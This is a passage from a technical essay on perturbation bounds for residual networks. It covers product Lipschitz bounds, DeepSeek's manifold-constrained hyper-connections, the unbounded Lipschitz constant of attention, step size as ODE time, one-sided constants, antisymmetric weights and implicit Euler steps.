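The product is about 1.8 × 10^13. It measures the contribution of the convolutions alone and is not a valid bound for the trained network, because the multipliers γ/σ could raise or lower it. The skip connections hardly matter at this size, since the route through all eight branches accounts for 77% of the sum over routes. Veit and colleagues found that short routes dominated the gradients in their trained network. Norms of unfolded weights are therefore a poor guide to how much a branch amplifies its input.

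Small errors in the norms also compound across layers. Delattre and colleagues compared several ways of bounding whole networks, using power iteration with zero padding as the reference. A faster method based on reshaped kernels gave a bound 88 times the reference for ResNet-18 and, on average, about 84,000 times for ResNet-152. Their own method gave 1.5 times the reference for ResNet-18 and 1.9 times for ResNet-152. The faster method relies on power iteration and can also underestimate a norm. It gave 2.03 for the skip connection of block 7, whose true norm is 2.05.

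The rule for residual blocks in the paper's appendix is wrong. It adds the Lipschitz constant of the branch to that of the network before it, but the two constants should be multiplied and the product added to the constant of the earlier network. For example, two blocks with F(x) = x multiply the difference between any two inputs by 4, but the appendix's rule gives 3.

### Hyper-connections and the gain of the skip path

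Language models have recently given the skip connection weights of its own in every block. In a design from 2024 called hyper-connections, several parallel copies of the features run through the network, usually four, and a small learned matrix mixes them at each layer. The update is

x_{k+1} = S_k x_k + P_k F_k(R_k x_k)

where S_k mixes the copies, R_k combines them into one input for the branch, and P_k distributes the branch's output among them. If these matrices are fixed, the factor for the block is ‖S_k‖ + ‖P_k‖‖R_k‖L_k. The skip path alone multiplies its input by the product of all the S_k, and nothing in the design keeps this product near 1.

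In *mHC*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2025) at the AI company DeepSeek measured that product in a language model with 27 billion parameters. They used the largest row sum in absolute value for the forward direction and the largest column sum for gradients. An ideal skip path would give 1 for both, but they found peaks of about 3,000. These sums are not spectral norms, though with four copies a row sum of 3,000 implies a spectral norm of at least 1,500. The model's loss also jumped unexpectedly after about 12,000 training steps, and its gradient norms became erratic. Going back to S_k = I would remove the problem but also most of the benefit, since the mixing matrix accounted for 0.022 of the total 0.027 reduction in loss when they tested the parts separately.

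Their solution, manifold-constrained hyper-connections, makes every S_k doubly stochastic, so its entries are nonnegative and every row and column sums to 1. Such a matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices, which only reorder the copies and so preserve length. Its norm is therefore at most 1, and it is exactly 1 because the matrix leaves any vector with equal entries unchanged. *Accelerating Birkhoff Projection for Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) points out that a product of doubly stochastic matrices is doubly stochastic, so this bound holds across any number of layers. Xie and colleagues produce the matrices by rescaling rows and columns in turn. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) notes that a finite number of these steps does not guarantee sums of exactly 1, so the norm may differ slightly from 1 in practice. The method added 6.7% to training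 time with four copies, and DeepSeek has since adopted it in the model series that *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes.

This work concerns the growth of signals and gradients during training, not adversarial attacks, and the constraint does less for perturbations than it might seem. The network computes part of S_k from the features themselves, so a perturbation δ changes the matrix as well as the vector:

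S(x + δ)(x + δ) − S(x)x = S(x + δ)δ + [S(x + δ) − S(x)]x

If S is doubly stochastic, the first term on the right is at most ‖δ‖. The second term depends on how quickly S changes with its input and on the size of x, and double stochasticity does not usefully bound it.

### Attention has no global constant

A transformer is also a residual network, but L_k may not exist for the branches that use attention. In self-attention, each token (a piece of text, represented by a vector) receives a weighted average of all the tokens. The weights come from dot products between tokens, which the softmax function turns into positive numbers that add up to 1. Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2021) that standard dot-product attention has no finite global Lipschitz constant.

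Three tokens with one feature each are enough to see why. Let their values be 0, s and −s, and set all learned weights to 1. The first token has a dot product of 0 with every token, so each gets a weight of one third and the average is 0. Now raise the first token's value slightly, to t. Its dot products with the other two become ts and −ts, which shifts weight from −s to s. To first order, the output moves by

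t (2s² + 1)/3

The amplification factor for this change is 1 when s = 1, 67 when s = 10 and about 6,700 when s = 100. Since s can be arbitrarily large, no single constant bounds the factor for all inputs.

The factor s² comes from multiplying features by features. A perturbation of the first token changes the weights by an amount proportional to s, and the weights then multiply values of size s. Softmax does not cause this growth. Luo and colleagues show that its Lipschitz constant is ½, correcting the value of 1 in earlier work.

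The product bound therefore does not apply to a branch that uses standard attention on unrestricted features. One remedy is to change the attention formula, and some transformers are trained with enforced Lipschitz constants. Another is to restrict the inputs to a bounded region, where the Lipschitz constant is finite but can grow with the square of the region's radius.

Ordinary transformers already have a partial restriction of this kind. Most current ones apply layer normalisation before attention to rescale each token's features to roughly a fixed size. But layer normalisation divides by the standard deviation of those features, so it strongly amplifies perturbations when the deviation is small. As in batch normalisation, a small constant added to the variance prevents division by zero. With the common value of 10⁻⁵, the amplification can reach 1/√10⁻⁵, or about 316, before counting any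 learned scale or the attention itself. The whole branch then has a finite L_k, but it is usually far too large to give a useful bound.

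## Step size and the reading of depth as time

The step size appears in every factor of the product bound, so reducing it while keeping the number of blocks fixed lowers the bound. Most experiments with residual networks do this. The idea of reducing the step size comes from differential equations, where smaller steps give a more accurate solution but more of them are needed to cover the same stretch of time. In a residual network, reducing the step size and adding enough blocks to keep the total time the same raises the bound.

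### Blocks as Euler steps

A differential equation dx/dt = F(x, t) specifies how fast and in which direction x moves at each moment. For dx/dt = x with x = 1 at time 0, the exact solution at time 1 is e, about 2.718. A single Euler step of size 1 adds the slope once and gives 2, while ten steps of size 0.1 multiply x by 1.1 ten times and give 2.594.

An Euler step is a residual block if x stands for the features and F for the branch of the current block, so depth corresponds to time. D blocks with the same step size h cover a total time T = hD. If the step sizes differ, T is their sum. A standard network of 27 blocks has h = 1, so T = 27.

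Weinan E (2017), in *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems*, used this correspondence to explain why very deep networks train most easily with an identity skip connection, as He et al. had found by experiment. Over hundreds of layers, features and gradients vanish or explode unless the derivative of each block is close to the identity. E also pointed out that a continuous system can't change its number of features, so a single equation can describe only the blocks between two changes in that number. A step size of 1 is acceptable in principle, because what matters is the training error and how efficient and stable the training is, not how accurately the network solves an equation.

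Haber and Ruthotto (2019), in *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks*, wrote the step size h into the block, partly to make the forward pass more stable. They noted that when depth is read as time, both T and the size of the weights control the depth of the network. Moving twice as fast for half as long leads to the same end point, so T means little by itself. If all the branches share a Lipschitz constant K, the exponential form of the bound is e^(KT), which depends only on the product KT.

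### Fixed depth and fixed time

With a fixed number of blocks, a smaller h shortens T, and the bound (1 + hK)^D falls toward 1. With a fixed T, a smaller h requires more blocks. The bound is then (1 + KT/D)^D, which rises toward e^(KT) as D grows. The table starts from 27 blocks with h = 1 and K = 1 and shrinks the step in both ways:

| Step size h | T with 27 blocks | Bound with 27 blocks | Blocks needed for T = 27 | Bound for T = 27 |
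|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 27 | 1.3 × 10^8 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 13 | 270 | 1.5 × 10^11 |
| 0.01 | 0.27 | 1.3 | 2,700 | 4.7 × 10^11 |
| toward 0 | 0 | 1 | no limit | 5.3 × 10^11 |

When the total time T is fixed, smaller steps raise the bound by a factor of up to about 4,000. The equation dx/dt = Kx multiplies the difference between any two solutions by e^(KT) over that time, and smaller steps approximate this growth more accurately.

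At fixed depth, a smaller h tightens the product bound but also limits how far the blocks can separate images of different classes, because the bound applies to any two inputs. With 27 blocks, h = 0.01 and K = 1, the blocks can increase the distance between two such images by at most 31%. At h = 0 they leave their input unchanged. More separation requires steeper branches, which raise K and cancel some or all of the improvement in the bound.

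### Does a step size of 1 destroy the bound?

Chu and colleagues proved their theorem for the fixed-time case. They then blamed residual networks' vulnerability on the step size, writing that h = 1 "destroys" the bound.

The derivation of the product bound works for every step size h. Rewriting the network also shows this. Twenty-seven blocks with h = 1 compute exactly the same function as 27 blocks with h = 1/27 and branches multiplied by 27, so perturbations grow equally in both, and KT is the same.

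The problem at h = 1 is the size of the constant, which remains large in the limit of small steps. The continuous network that Chu and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 ran to T = 500, where K = 1 would give a constant of about 10^217. They acknowledge in their discussion that the bound depends on the Lipschitz constant and not on h.

### Linear growth and the stray √d

The forward bound of Zhang and colleagues, ε + hDM, rises only linearly with depth, but it is consistent with the exponential growth in the table. M limits the change in a branch's output, not the branch's slope, and this limit has to hold even in the last block, where the perturbation may already have grown.

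Suppose that 27 branches all compute F(x) = x and that h = 0.1. The perturbation grows by a factor of 1.1 per block, enters the last block at 11.9ε and leaves it at 13ε. M must be at least 11.9ε, so the linear formula gives a limit of at least 33ε. The formula looks linear in depth, but here M grows exponentially with depth. The bound is linear only if M stays fixed as blocks are added, which happens if the branch outputs are bounded. If a branch with d features ends in tanh, whose values lie between −1 and 1, then M is at most 2√d, whereas the outputs of a ReLU branch have no such bound.

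Zhang and colleagues proved a bound of (√d + hC)^D on gradients, where C bounds the norm of each branch's Jacobian. In the proof, they take the norm of the identity matrix as 1 where it first appears but as √d in every later factor. If it is taken as 1 throughout, the same steps give (1 + hC)^D.

Zhang and colleagues used this result to argue that deeper networks need a smaller h. The corrected limit supports that advice more strongly than their own formula does, provided that C does not rise when h falls. With 10,000 features, C = 1 and 27 blocks, reducing h from 1 to 0.1 lowers their limit by only 21%, but it lowers the corrected limit from 1.3 × 10^8 to 13.

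### Moving the step size into the weights

Whether C or K rises depends on training, because h is not a separate property of the function that a network computes. For a branch with two weight matrices,

h W_2 ReLU(W_1 x) = (h W_2) ReLU(W_1 x)

so a block with step size 0.1 is identical to a block with step size 1 and a last matrix one tenth as large. If the branch ends in batch normalisation, the learned scale and offset can take up the factor. If it ends in ReLU, a positive factor can move inside, since h ReLU(z) = ReLU(hz), as Cohen, Cont and colleagues (2021) noted in *Scaling Properties of Deep Residual Networks*. A branch that ends in tanh is an exception. Its output never exceeds h in absolute value, and no choice of weights inside the tanh can remove that cap.

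For the usual ReLU blocks, then, every positive h allows the same set of functions, and h can only affect which of them training reaches. The effective matrix is V = hW_2. If W_2 starts at its usual random size and h = 0.1, V starts at a tenth of the size it would have at h = 1, so each block begins closer to the identity. V also changes more slowly during training. If η is the learning rate and G is the gradient of the loss with respect to V, a step of gradient descent changes W_2 by −ηhG and so changes V by −ηh²G. For the same G, the change in V at h = 0.1 is a hundredth of the change at h = 1.

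Weight decay adds a penalty proportional to ‖W_2‖² (usually with the Frobenius norm). In terms of the effective weights V = hW_2, the penalty is proportional to ‖V‖²/h², so for the same function it is 100 times as large at h = 0.1 as at h = 1. This favours smaller effective weights, so a small h could lower the actual products h_k L_k, though it doesn't have to.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that training does not simply compensate for a smaller step size h by enlarging the weights. They trained a 218-layer network on CIFAR-10, twice at each step size, and averaged the weights of layer 2 over all training iterations. The averages were 51.12 and 105.63 at h = 1, and 4.54 and 4.10 at h = 0.1. Simple compensation would have made the weights ten times larger at h = 0.1, but they were more than ten times smaller.

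This rules out simple compensation in that layer, but it is weak evidence about Lipschitz constants. Batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of the convolution before it, so rescaling the weights does not change the loss. The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the weight vector, and a plain gradient step always increases the vector's norm, by more when the gradient is larger. Zhang and colleagues saw exploding gradients early in training at h = 1, which could by itself explain the large weights there. Comparing the branches would require their norms with the batch normalisation folded in, and for more than one layer.

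### What smaller steps did in experiments

The clearest benefit of a small h is that it makes deep networks easier to train. When Zhang and colleagues removed batch normalisation, two of five training runs of a 110-layer network failed at h = 1, while h = 0.1 gave much better results with little variation between runs. With the Adam optimiser and a 218-layer network, training failed with h = 1 at starting learning rates above 0.3 but still worked with h = 0.1. One would expect this if a small h acts partly as a lower learning rate for the branches.

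They also searched for the best step size h on CIFAR-10, trying values from 0.001 to 20. Networks of 110 and 218 layers did best near 0.1, while a 20-layer network did well anywhere from 0.1 to 2. On AG-NEWS, a set of news texts, the best values were about 0.5 for 17 layers and 0.3 for 49. At h = 0.001 accuracy fell, although results varied little between runs. Training the 110-layer image network often failed at step sizes of 5 or more. On AG-NEWS, three of five runs failed at 0.8 and above.

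These searches measured accuracy on ordinary test data. To study robustness, Zhang and colleagues added noise to the training inputs and tested the networks on clean inputs. Networks with h = 0.1 were more accurate than those with h = 1 at every noise level, both with 218 layers on CIFAR-10 and with 49 layers on AG-NEWS. But this experiment doesn't test the perturbation bound, which describes how a fixed network responds when its input changes. Very deep networks with h = 1 were already less accurate after training on clean data, so the result may only show again that small steps help training.

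Yang and colleagues tested their bound more directly. They trained three 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10, one with a step size h of 1, one with h = 0.01 and one with learned step sizes, then added Gaussian noise to the test images. Accuracy fell quickly with noise for both fixed step sizes. The network with h = 0.01 was significantly less accurate than the one with h = 1, but its loss rose much less. They took the smaller rise in loss as support for their bound, in which a small step limits the effect of a perturbation.

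However, a slowly rising loss does not imply robustness. A classifier that gives each of the ten classes a probability of 10% has a loss of 2.3 on every image, however noisy, but is useless. The network with h = 0.01 may have had a flatter loss partly because it was less confident. If its branches had K = 1, the bound would limit perturbation growth over its 27 blocks to a factor of 1.3. Its accuracy still dropped quickly, so either training made the branches steeper than that, or the classes were so close together in the final features that even a little noise could mix them up.

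The network with learned step sizes was more accurate than both others at all noise levels, but at noise levels above 0.5 its loss was higher than that of the network with h = 0.01. Its step sizes come from a controller, a small recurrent network that takes the weights of each block as input and keeps a memory of earlier steps. After training, one can discard the controller and keep only the step sizes. On ImageNet, step sizes from the controller lowered the error of a 50-layer network from 24.42% to 23.63%, while step sizes trained as ordinary parameters lowered it to 24.12%.

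In a 101-layer network trained this way, the average step size was about 0.51 in the first blocks of the third and fourth stages (a stage is a run of blocks with the same feature size). It was 0.66 in the next block of the fourth stage, and 0.85, 0.93 and 0.95 in the three blocks of the last stage. Yang and colleagues suggested that the early steps should stay small to prevent instability from accumulating. Their bound doesn't support this, because it is a product, and swapping the step sizes of two blocks with equal norms leaves it unchanged. The controller was also trained for accuracy and could only output values between 0 and 1, so the late steps were close to the maximum.

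Gaussian noise is a poor substitute for an attack because random perturbations usually do far less harm than adversarial ones. Of these studies, only the one by Chu and colleagues tested different step sizes against adversarial images. They trained eleven 56-layer networks on CIFAR-10, with h from 1 down to 10^−10 in powers of ten. Step sizes of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 gave no obvious robustness. At 10^−8 and below, the networks were hard to train and did badly even on clean images.

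They used the single-step gradient-sign attack of Goodfellow and colleagues, with perturbations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 per pixel. They computed the perturbations on a separate network with three residual blocks and then applied them to the eleven networks. A direct attack on each network would probably have done more damage, since transferred attacks are usually weaker. However, the perturbations were very large. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey. A small h might still help against much smaller perturbations, but this experiment could not have detected that.

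The experiment also changed h at fixed depth, whereas the theorem it was meant to test keeps T fixed. At h = 0.001, the 27 blocks cover a time of only 0.027. Chu and colleagues concluded that residual networks cannot be naturally robust. The evidence better supports the narrower conclusion that a small step size does not by itself protect a network trained in the ordinary way.

### Do deep networks approach a differential equation?

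The product bound does not need a differential equation behind the network. But if trained networks did approach one as they got deeper, results about the equation would carry over to them. Sander, Ablin and Peyré (2022), in *Do Residual Neural Networks discretize Neural Ordinary Differential Equations?*, examined when this happens for networks with h = 1/D, so that T = 1. They compared each network with an equation whose right-hand side passes smoothly from one branch to the next. The distance between the network's features and the equation's solution is at most

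A (e^K − 1) / (2DK)

where K is the Lipschitz constant of the right-hand side and A is the largest acceleration along the solution.

The gap need not close with depth, because A can grow as fast as the D in the denominator. If neighbouring blocks differ by a fixed amount, the right-hand side of the equation must change by that amount within a time of 1/D, so the acceleration is of order D and cancels the D in the denominator. In one example from Sander and colleagues, each block has a single weight, the weights alternate between 1 and −1, and each branch outputs the square of its weight. Every branch outputs 1, so the network moves its input by 1 in total. In an equation that interpolates the weights, they pass through zero between neighbouring blocks, and the input moves by only 1/3, which leaves a gap of 2/3 at any depth.

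For linear branches, Sander and colleagues proved that if neighbouring blocks start within order 1/D of each other and the initial loss is small enough, training keeps them that close and the network approaches a differential equation at rate 1/D. *Implicit regularization of deep residual networks towards neural ODEs* (2023) also connects trained networks to differential equations. One of its starting points is a network whose branches all output zero, which corresponds to dx/dt = 0.

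Ordinary image networks don't seem to meet such conditions. To save memory during training, Sander and colleagues tried recomputing the features backwards, estimating x_k as x_{k+1} minus the step size times F_k(x_{k+1}). This works if each block changes the features only slightly. It failed for a 101-layer network on ImageNet, but worked for refining very deep networks that had first been trained with the same weights in every block.

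The usual initialisation draws each block's weights independently. According to *Scaling ResNets in the Large-depth Regime* (2022), independent weights with a step size of 1/√D lead to a stochastic differential equation, in which random noise continually changes the features. A step size of 1/D leads to an ordinary differential equation if the weights vary smoothly from block to block.

The square root can be explained with a simple model in which each branch is an independent random rotation, so L_k = 1. The branch's output is on average perpendicular to its input, so the expected squared length of a perturbation grows by a factor of 1 + h² per block. Over 1,000 blocks, the root-mean-square growth is 2^500 with h = 1 and 1.65 with h = 1/√1000, while with h = 1/1000 the perturbation hardly changes. The product bound for h = 1/√1000 is still about 3 × 10^13, because it covers the worst case,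 in which all 1,000 branches add to the perturbation in the same direction.

Networks also seem to be more accurate with a step size of 1/√D than with 1/D. Zhang and colleagues found that a step size of about 0.1 worked best for networks of 54 and 108 blocks, which is close to 1/√D (0.14 and 0.10) and well above 1/D (0.019 and 0.009). Their search was too coarse to establish a scaling law, but Dherin and Munn's networks of 1,000 blocks were also more accurate with 1/√D. The theory is less complete for this scaling. *Infinite ResNets are Gaussian Mean ODEs* (2026) gives a simple description of very large residual networks and bounds how fast they approach it, but leaves open how much of this extends to the stochastic case.

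Cohen and colleagues trained fully connected networks of up to about 10,000 layers, with trainable step sizes, to measure how training changes the weights. They used synthetic data and handwritten digits, with only 10 and 25 features so that such depths were feasible. With tanh, the learned step size fell roughly as D^−0.7 and the weights as D^−0.2 or D^−0.3, and the weights varied smoothly from layer to layer. That points to an ordinary differential equation, though not the one that earlier work had assumed. With ReLU, the weights had a smooth trend plus substantial noise, and the step size repeatedly changed sign between layers. A stochastic equation describes this case better. Neither kind of equation fitted some other architectures. A follow-up, *Asymptotic Analysis of Deep Residual Networks* (2022), again found that trained weights scale differently from what the literature on differential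 equations usually assumes.

The activation function also affects how the product bound, whose logarithm is at most Σ h_k L_k, can grow with depth. In the tanh networks, the step size times the weights fell roughly as D^−0.9 or D^−1, so this sum hardly grows with depth. In the ReLU networks, Cohen and colleagues found that the sum of the squared norms, with the step sizes included, stayed below some limit R² as depth increased. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives Σ h_k L_k ≤ R√D, so the bound could still grow as fast as e^(R√D), even though training had reduced the weights of each block.

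## When a residual block shrinks perturbations

For a block with step size 1 and branch F(x) = −x, the product bound gives a factor of 2 although the true factor is 0, because the bound ignores the direction of the branch's push. Squared lengths keep the direction. Write Δ for the change in the branch's output, F(x + δ) − F(x). Then

‖δ + hΔ‖² = ‖δ‖² + 2h δ·Δ + h²‖Δ‖²

The middle term is negative if the branch pushes the clean and perturbed features toward each other. The last term can only add length, but it is proportional to h², so for small steps the middle term usually determines whether the perturbation grows.

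### The one-sided Lipschitz constant

The one-sided Lipschitz constant of a branch F is the smallest number μ such that

(u − v)·(F(u) − F(v)) ≤ μ ‖u − v‖²

for every pair of inputs u and v. It lies between −L and L, and if it is negative, the branch pulls every pair of points together. The branches x, −x and a 90° rotation, which share the same product bound, have one-sided constants of 1, −1 and 0.

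For a linear branch with matrix G, μ is the largest eigenvalue of the symmetric part of G, (G + Gᵀ)/2. Numerical analysts call this the logarithmic norm of G. The rest of G, A = (G − Gᵀ)/2, is antisymmetric, meaning Aᵀ = −A. It sends every vector v to a perpendicular one, so v·Av = 0 and A has no effect on μ. The 2×2 matrix W from the first section, with rows (0.8, 1.2) and (0, 0.8), has norm 1.6 and one-sided constant μ = 1.4. Replacing W with −W leaves the norm at 1.6 but changes μ to −0.2. For a nonlinear branch on a convex region, μ is the largest logarithmic norm of its Jacobians over that region.

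If we treat depth as continuous time, μ alone limits how much perturbations can grow. Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) prove this in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* when the eigenvalues of the Jacobian's symmetric part always lie between ν and μ. After time T, the distance between any two solutions is then between e^(νT) and e^(μT) times the starting distance. The factor e^(μT) replaces e^(KT) in the exponential form of the product bound, and it decreases with depth if μ is negative.

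### How small the step must be

A real network takes finite steps, and a finite step can overshoot. The solutions of dx/dt = −4x decay to zero, but a block with F(x) = −4x and h = 1 turns x into −3x, which triples every difference. Katende (2025), in *A Learning Stability Profile for Finite-Dimensional Learning Dynamics*, gives a condition that rules this out. Suppose that at every input the symmetric part of the branch's Jacobian G has no eigenvalue above −m, for some m > 0, and that ‖G‖ is at most M. For any vector v of length 1,

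‖(I + hG)v‖² = 1 + 2h v·Gv + h²‖Gv‖²

The first assumption makes v·Gv at most −m, and the second makes ‖Gv‖ at most M, so

‖I + hG‖² ≤ 1 − 2hm + h²M²

The right side is below 1 when 0 < h < 2m/M² and is smallest at h = m/M². Because the assumptions hold at every input, they hold along the whole line segment between the clean and perturbed features, so the bound applies to perturbations of any size.

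With m = 0.5, M = 1 and h = 0.5, the right side is 0.75. Each block then multiplies a perturbation's norm by at most √0.75, or about 0.87, and 27 blocks multiply it by at most about 0.02. The product bound for the same network is 1.5^27, or about 5.7 × 10^4. The new limit is exact for a branch that rotates its input by 120°. This branch has m = 0.5 and M = 1, and with h = 0.5 each block multiplies the norm of every perturbation by exactly √0.75.

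Reducing h at fixed depth always reduces the product bound, but it does not always reduce the new limit. With the same m and M, the limit for 27 blocks is 0.28 at h = 0.1, because the steps are too small to provide much damping. The limit is 1 at h = 1 and about 1,900 at h = 1.5, where overshooting is possible.

Ordinary residual blocks cannot meet the assumption that m > 0. In the basic block, W_1 is square. If W_1 is invertible, some input makes every entry negative before the ReLU, and the branch is constant near that input. If W_1 is not invertible, moving the input in some direction never changes the branch's output. Either way, some perturbation passes through the block unchanged. A ReLU branch needs more hidden features than inputs to bring every pair of points closer together, as in ReLU(−x) − ReLU(x) = −x, which uses two hidden features for one input.

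An ordinary branch could at best have m = 0, which would limit growth to a factor of √(1 + h²M²) per block. With h = 0.5 and M = 1, a perturbation could then grow by a factor of about 20 over 27 blocks, still far below the product bound. But ordinary training does not keep the one-sided constant at or below zero.

### Eigenvalue conditions and transient growth

Work on stable residual networks often uses a different condition, which concerns the eigenvalues of the Jacobian itself. For the continuous system, Haber and Ruthotto require that no eigenvalue has a positive real part and that the weights change slowly enough with depth. For Euler steps, they require

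|1 + hλ| ≤ 1

for every eigenvalue λ of every block's Jacobian. They illustrate this with three networks of ten identical layers, with two features, tanh and h = 0.1. Near the origin tanh has slope 1, so one can calculate how much a small perturbation grows there:

| Weights | Eigenvalues | One-sided constant | Largest growth over 10 blocks | Product bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diverging | 2, 2 | 3 | 13 | 16.5 |
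| Contracting | −2, −2 | −1 | 0.31 | 16.5 |
| Rotating | i, −i | 0 | 1.05 | 2.6 |

In these three cases the eigenvalues and the one-sided constant agree on whether perturbations grow or shrink, apart from the small growth in the rotating network. In general they can disagree. Suppose that a block has the matrix

I + hG = [[0.5, 5], [0, 0.5]]

Both eigenvalues are 0.5, well within the condition. But the block sends (0, 1) to (5, 0.5), and the block's spectral norm is about 5.05. With h = 1, the one-sided constant of G is 2, which correctly indicates growth.

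If the network repeats this block, the growth is temporary, a pattern numerical analysts call transient growth. The norm of the whole stack is 5.01 after two blocks, 1.56 after five, 0.94 after six and about 0.1 after ten. A classifier that reads the features after three blocks would receive some perturbations at 3.75 times their original size.

Even the eventual decay depends on repeating the same matrix, and the Jacobians of a real network change from block to block. If the matrix alternates with its transpose, both eigenvalues of every block are still 0.5, but the perturbation that one block stretches most comes out in the direction that the next block stretches most. Ten such blocks multiply some perturbations by about 10.8 million, which is the product of the ten norms.

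The condition also allows |1 + hλ| to equal 1, and perturbations can then grow without limit even when every block is identical. For example, the matrix [[1, 1], [0, 1]] has both eigenvalues equal to 1, but its 100th power has a norm of about 100. Katende points out that a growth rate of zero rules out exponential growth but not slower growth like this.

In *Dynamical System Inspired Adaptive Time Stepping Controller for Residual Network Families*, Yang and colleagues describe the eigenvalue condition as similar in form to the product bound. Despite this similarity, the product bound limits growth in any network that meets its premises, while the eigenvalue condition does so only with further assumptions.

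Haber and Ruthotto also assume that the weights change slowly from layer to layer. They refer to a more exact version of the theory that uses kinematic eigenvalues, but they don't say how slow the change must be, and Meunier and colleagues call the requirement blurry. To encourage slow change, Haber and Ruthotto add a penalty on the squared difference between the weights of neighbouring layers. Ordinary weight decay doesn't do this, because it penalises only the size of the weights. Slow change can't be taken for granted, since Cohen and colleagues found substantial noise from layer to layer in the weights of the trained ReLU networks they measured.

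One way to make the argument rigorous is to find a single measure of size that shrinks at every block, even if Euclidean length does not. Katende proves a theorem of this kind. Let V be such a measure, with V(z) always between a‖z‖² and b‖z‖². If every block multiplies V by at most ρ², then n blocks multiply the Euclidean length by at most

√(b/a) ρⁿ

The factor √(b/a) allows transient growth. For the repeated matrix above, one can measure perturbations with the second feature weighted 20 times as heavily as the first. Each block then shrinks every perturbation to at most 0.64 of its weighted size, so ten blocks multiply its ordinary size by at most 20 × 0.64^10, or about 0.23. The true maximum is 0.1. The same measure fails for the transposed matrix, which can increase a perturbation's weighted size by a factor of 100, and the alternating network shows that no measure can work for both matrices.

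The Jacobian's eigenvalues can also have positive real parts when the weight matrix's eigenvalues all have negative real parts. Haber and Ruthotto argue that checking the weight matrix's eigenvalues is enough because activation functions never have a negative slope, but this isn't true for every matrix. For example, [[1, 2], [−4, −3]] has eigenvalues −1 ± 2i. If the activation has slope 1 at the first feature and 0.1 at the second, the Jacobian is [[1, 2], [−0.4, −0.3]], whose eigenvalues have real part +0.35.

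### Antisymmetric weights

Haber and Ruthotto concluded that the real parts of the Jacobian's eigenvalues should be close to zero, so that the network neither amplifies perturbations much nor erases information. Their simplest design uses antisymmetric weights. *Differential equations as models of deep neural networks* (2019) describes their effect as a rotation in feature space. An antisymmetric convolution kernel changes sign when reversed, as (−1, 0, 1) does.

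For a linear branch, the continuous system preserves the length of every perturbation, since the push is always perpendicular to it. An Euler step does not. It moves along the tangent of a circle and so ends slightly outside it. *Return of ChebNet*, a paper on networks for graph data, writes out the calculation. According to *Return of ChebNet* (2025), the squared norm of the step is the largest eigenvalue of

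I + h(A + Aᵀ) + h²AᵀA

If A is antisymmetric, the term in h vanishes and the term in h² remains. For a rotation at speed w, each step multiplies the perturbation's length by √(1 + h²w²). With h = 0.1 and w = 1, 100 steps multiply the length by about 1.64, while the product bound is 1.1^100, or about 13,800.

With antisymmetric weights, which *Return of ChebNet* describes as protection against exponential growth, perturbations still grow exponentially in the number of blocks, but at a much lower rate. For a fixed total time, smaller steps reduce this growth but raise the product bound. Over a total time of 10, the growth factor is 32 with ten steps of size 1, 1.64 with 100 steps of size 0.1, and 1.05 with 1,000 steps of size 0.01.

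To counter this growth, Haber and Ruthotto subtract a small multiple of the identity from the antisymmetric matrix, giving the weights

(K − Kᵀ − γI)/2

In the linear example with h = 0.1 and w = 1, a γ just above 0.1 is enough to stop the growth. But a large γ can erase differences that the classifier needs.

Haber and Ruthotto also propose a scheme that splits the features into two halves, y and z, and alternately updates each using the latest value of the other. One half uses the weights K and the other uses −Kᵀ, so the combined matrix is antisymmetric for any K. In the linear example, with h = 0.1 and w = 1, this scheme never increases a perturbation's length by more than about 5%, however many steps it runs. They tested it with 5,000 identical tanh layers, and the features neither exploded nor vanished.

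Antisymmetric weights guarantee less when the activation is nonlinear. The Jacobian is then DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of the activation's slopes. *Reversible Architectures for Arbitrarily Deep Residual Neural Networks* (2017) proves that the eigenvalues of DA are purely imaginary, which avoids the problem described above for a general weight matrix. But DA isn't antisymmetric unless the slopes match. Meunier and colleagues show that only a linear function can have an antisymmetric Jacobian at every input.

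Perturbations can therefore grow even in the continuous system. Let A have rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), with slopes of 1 and 0.1. The perturbation (0, 1) then moves along an ellipse instead of a circle, and a quarter of the way round its length is √10, or about 3.2. If the slopes stay the same, the perturbation shrinks again in the next quarter, but if they swap then, it grows by another factor of √10 and reaches length 10. The slopes depend on the features and on each block's weights and offsets, so nothing in the design prevents such swaps.

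### Implicit Euler steps

The implicit Euler method uses the slope at the end of each step instead of the start:

x_{k+1} = x_k + h F(x_{k+1})

The unknown x_{k+1} appears on both sides, so the network has to solve an equation at every block. In return, it can take long steps without overshooting. Let Δ now be the change in the branch's output at the new features, so that δ_{k+1} = δ_k + hΔ. Taking the dot product with δ_{k+1} gives

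‖δ_{k+1}‖² = δ_{k+1}·δ_k + h δ_{k+1}·Δ ≤ ‖δ_{k+1}‖‖δ_k‖ − hm‖δ_{k+1}‖²

and therefore

‖δ_{k+1}‖ ≤ ‖δ_k‖ / (1 + hm)

This holds for every positive h, however large M is. With F(x) = −4x and h = 1, an implicit step divides every difference by 5, while the forward step triples its size. With m = 0.5 and h = 0.5, 27 implicit blocks multiply a difference by at most about 0.002.

For antisymmetric weights, an implicit step shrinks a perturbation, whereas a forward step enlarges it. Each implicit step multiplies the perturbation's length by 1/√(1 + h²w²), which leaves 0.61 of the original length after the same 100 steps. Meunier and colleagues mistakenly write that the implicit method increases the norm in this case. The midpoint rule, which uses the average of the features before and after the step, preserves the length exactly. Some designs use it to build layers that cannot enlarge a perturbation.

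An implicit step does not help if the branch pushes points apart. For F(x) = x and h = 0.5, a forward step multiplies differences by 1.5 and an implicit step multiplies them by 2. Solving the implicit equation also takes a lot of computation. Meunier and colleagues tried implicit steps in image classifiers and found that training took prohibitively long and the early results were uncompetitive.

### Symmetric weights and the variants of Zhang and Schaeffer

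A forward step can also be safe without m > 0 if the branch has a suitable structure. Zhang and Schaeffer (2018), in *Forward Stability of ResNet and Its Variants*, studied the original block, including the ReLU after the addition, and wrote it with a minus sign:

x_{k+1} = ReLU(x_k − A_2 ReLU(A_1 x_k + b_1) + b_2)

The minus sign alone changes nothing, because training can choose either sign for A_2. They then considered two restrictions on the weights.

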